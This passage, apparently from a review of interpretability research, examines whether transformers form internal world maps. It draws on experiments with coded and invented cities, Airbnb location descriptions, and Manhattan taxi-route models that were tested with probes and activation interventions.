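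This experiment shows that a language model can build a map from statements and use it, but it is little evidence of whether models build one from ordinary text. A single distance and bearing from a known place fixes a position exactly, and the training text here relates each place to about 800 others. Ordinary text is vague and incomplete, and its region names and vocabulary are easier clues for a model to use. The additional training also made the model lose its general language ability.

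### New cities in a trained map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, kept the real locations of 5,075 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants but replaced their names with codes such as "c_1234". Park trained small transformers from scratch on seven geometric tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or the area of a triangle. The training data contained only codes and answers, not coordinates. This design removes prose and spelling as confounds, provided the numbering of the codes does not follow geography. However, the cities still cluster as they do on Earth.

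The layout of the cities depended on the training task. Models trained only on angles arranged them in a sheet, while models trained only on distances arranged them in threads. A linear probe could still recover coordinates in most cases. Training on several tasks made the layouts more alike, even between models that had no task in common. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the leading principal components, computed without the true coordinates, looked like a world map.

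Park then tested whether all the tasks use this one map. He added Atlantis, a group of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, and trained the seven-task model further on examples of a single task that included these cities. If every task relied on the same map, the model should then have been able to use the new cities in the other tasks too. It could when the training task was angles, but when the training task was distances, it could use the new cities only for distances.

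Training on distance examples together with another task gave worse results than the better of the two tasks alone. After training that included distances, a probe trained on ordinary cities misplaced the Atlantis cities, with errors nearly ten times as large as after training without distances. A model trained on Atlantis from the start placed its cities as accurately as others, so their mid-ocean location did not cause the errors.

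The failure is in how the seven-task model learns new cities, so the model may still use its map for the old ones. But it is a warning for studies of ordinary language models, because a model can have a map that is easy to read with a probe and still learn to answer distance questions about new places in some other way. Park's models are small and were trained only on geometry tasks, so we don't know whether large models behave this way.

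### Real cities without place names

The Airbnb study by Chu and colleagues removes much less, because it uses real descriptions and replaces only the place name in the input with coordinates. The data contain about 226,000 pairs of locations and descriptions for Los Angeles and 220,000 for London. The researchers divided each city into grid cells and withheld 20% of the cells at random.

The advantage of the continuous encoding in the withheld areas is small. The researchers scored descriptions by how close their meaning was to that of real ones, with 1 as a perfect match. In Los Angeles, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.552 with the continuous encoding and 0.533 with coordinates written as text. Copying the descriptions of the four nearest training locations scored 0.521.

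The model therefore does slightly better than copying neighbouring cells, but the gaps it has to fill are small. The Los Angeles cells are about 550 metres wide, and the chance that all four cells bordering a withheld cell are also withheld is 1 in 625. The study includes no intervention. Because the input contains the coordinates, the study also cannot show whether a model computes a place's position from its name alone.

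### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The best-known evidence against trusting probes comes from models of taxi rides. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on routes through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions such as "N" or "SW". They used three training sets: shortest routes, shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and random walks.

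All three models passed the usual tests of whether a model has learned the city. Nearly 100% of the turns they ranked highest were legal, and probes identified the taxi's current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. But predicting legal turns is a weak test, because many intersections allow the same turns. Vafa and colleagues therefore took pairs of routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, and checked whether the model accepted the same continuations after both. A perfect model would score 1. The random-walk model scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.10 or less.

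The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Occasional errors did not seem to explain this, because real routes with errors inserted at the same rate gave a map much closer to Manhattan. The weakness affected navigation when the researchers forced detours. Replacing 1% of turns with the legal turn that the shortest-route model ranked lowest reduced its share of valid routes from 99% to 66%.

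Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the same models and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. They computed a direction for each intersection by subtracting the overall average activation from the average at that intersection. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they "teleported" it by subtracting the direction for its real intersection and adding the direction for another intersection, also one move from the destination but requiring a different turn. In a sample of 200 cases, the model chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used random intersection directions and never without an edit. Directions taken from a probe succeeded at most 59% of the time.

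| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Same continuations after two routes | Intersections where teleporting works in over half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 15% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 17% |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 94% |

The probe scores in the table are all high, but teleporting works reliably only in the random-walk model. That model has an accurate street map and uses it, so its incoherent routes need another explanation. The criticism by Vafa and colleagues still applies to the two models trained on shortest routes.

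Beckmann and colleagues trace these errors to interference, because the directions for thousands of intersections share a small part of the activation space. When the taxi has driven a long way and is still far from its destination, which rarely happens in training, the signal for its true position weakens and the model can confuse it with another intersection. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for continuations from 0.52 to 0.69. A model that gives bad answers may therefore still have a map, though a good probe score doesn't prove that the model uses it.

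The model also encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. Fixing this encoding at north or south made the taxi drive that way. When the encoding was removed, the taxi still made legal turns but had much more trouble reaching distant destinations. The model therefore uses spatial information to steer the taxi, although it might have memorised the directions between many pairs of intersections instead of computing them from the positions of the taxi and its destination.

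A linear readout recovers latitude and longitude from the intersection directions with an R² of 0.988, but Beckmann and colleagues note that they did not show that the model uses this layout. The model could pass the teleporting test without coordinates if it had one label per intersection, linked to that intersection's legal turns and connecting streets.

The taxi data contain no place names, regional vocabulary or countries, and nearly every prediction depends on where the taxi is. An ordinary language model can predict most sentences about Toulouse without knowing where it lies, so training puts less pressure on it to learn or use a map. However, it can be tested on the distance to Paris from any point in France, whereas the taxi model can't be tested on turns between intersections because no turn is correct there.
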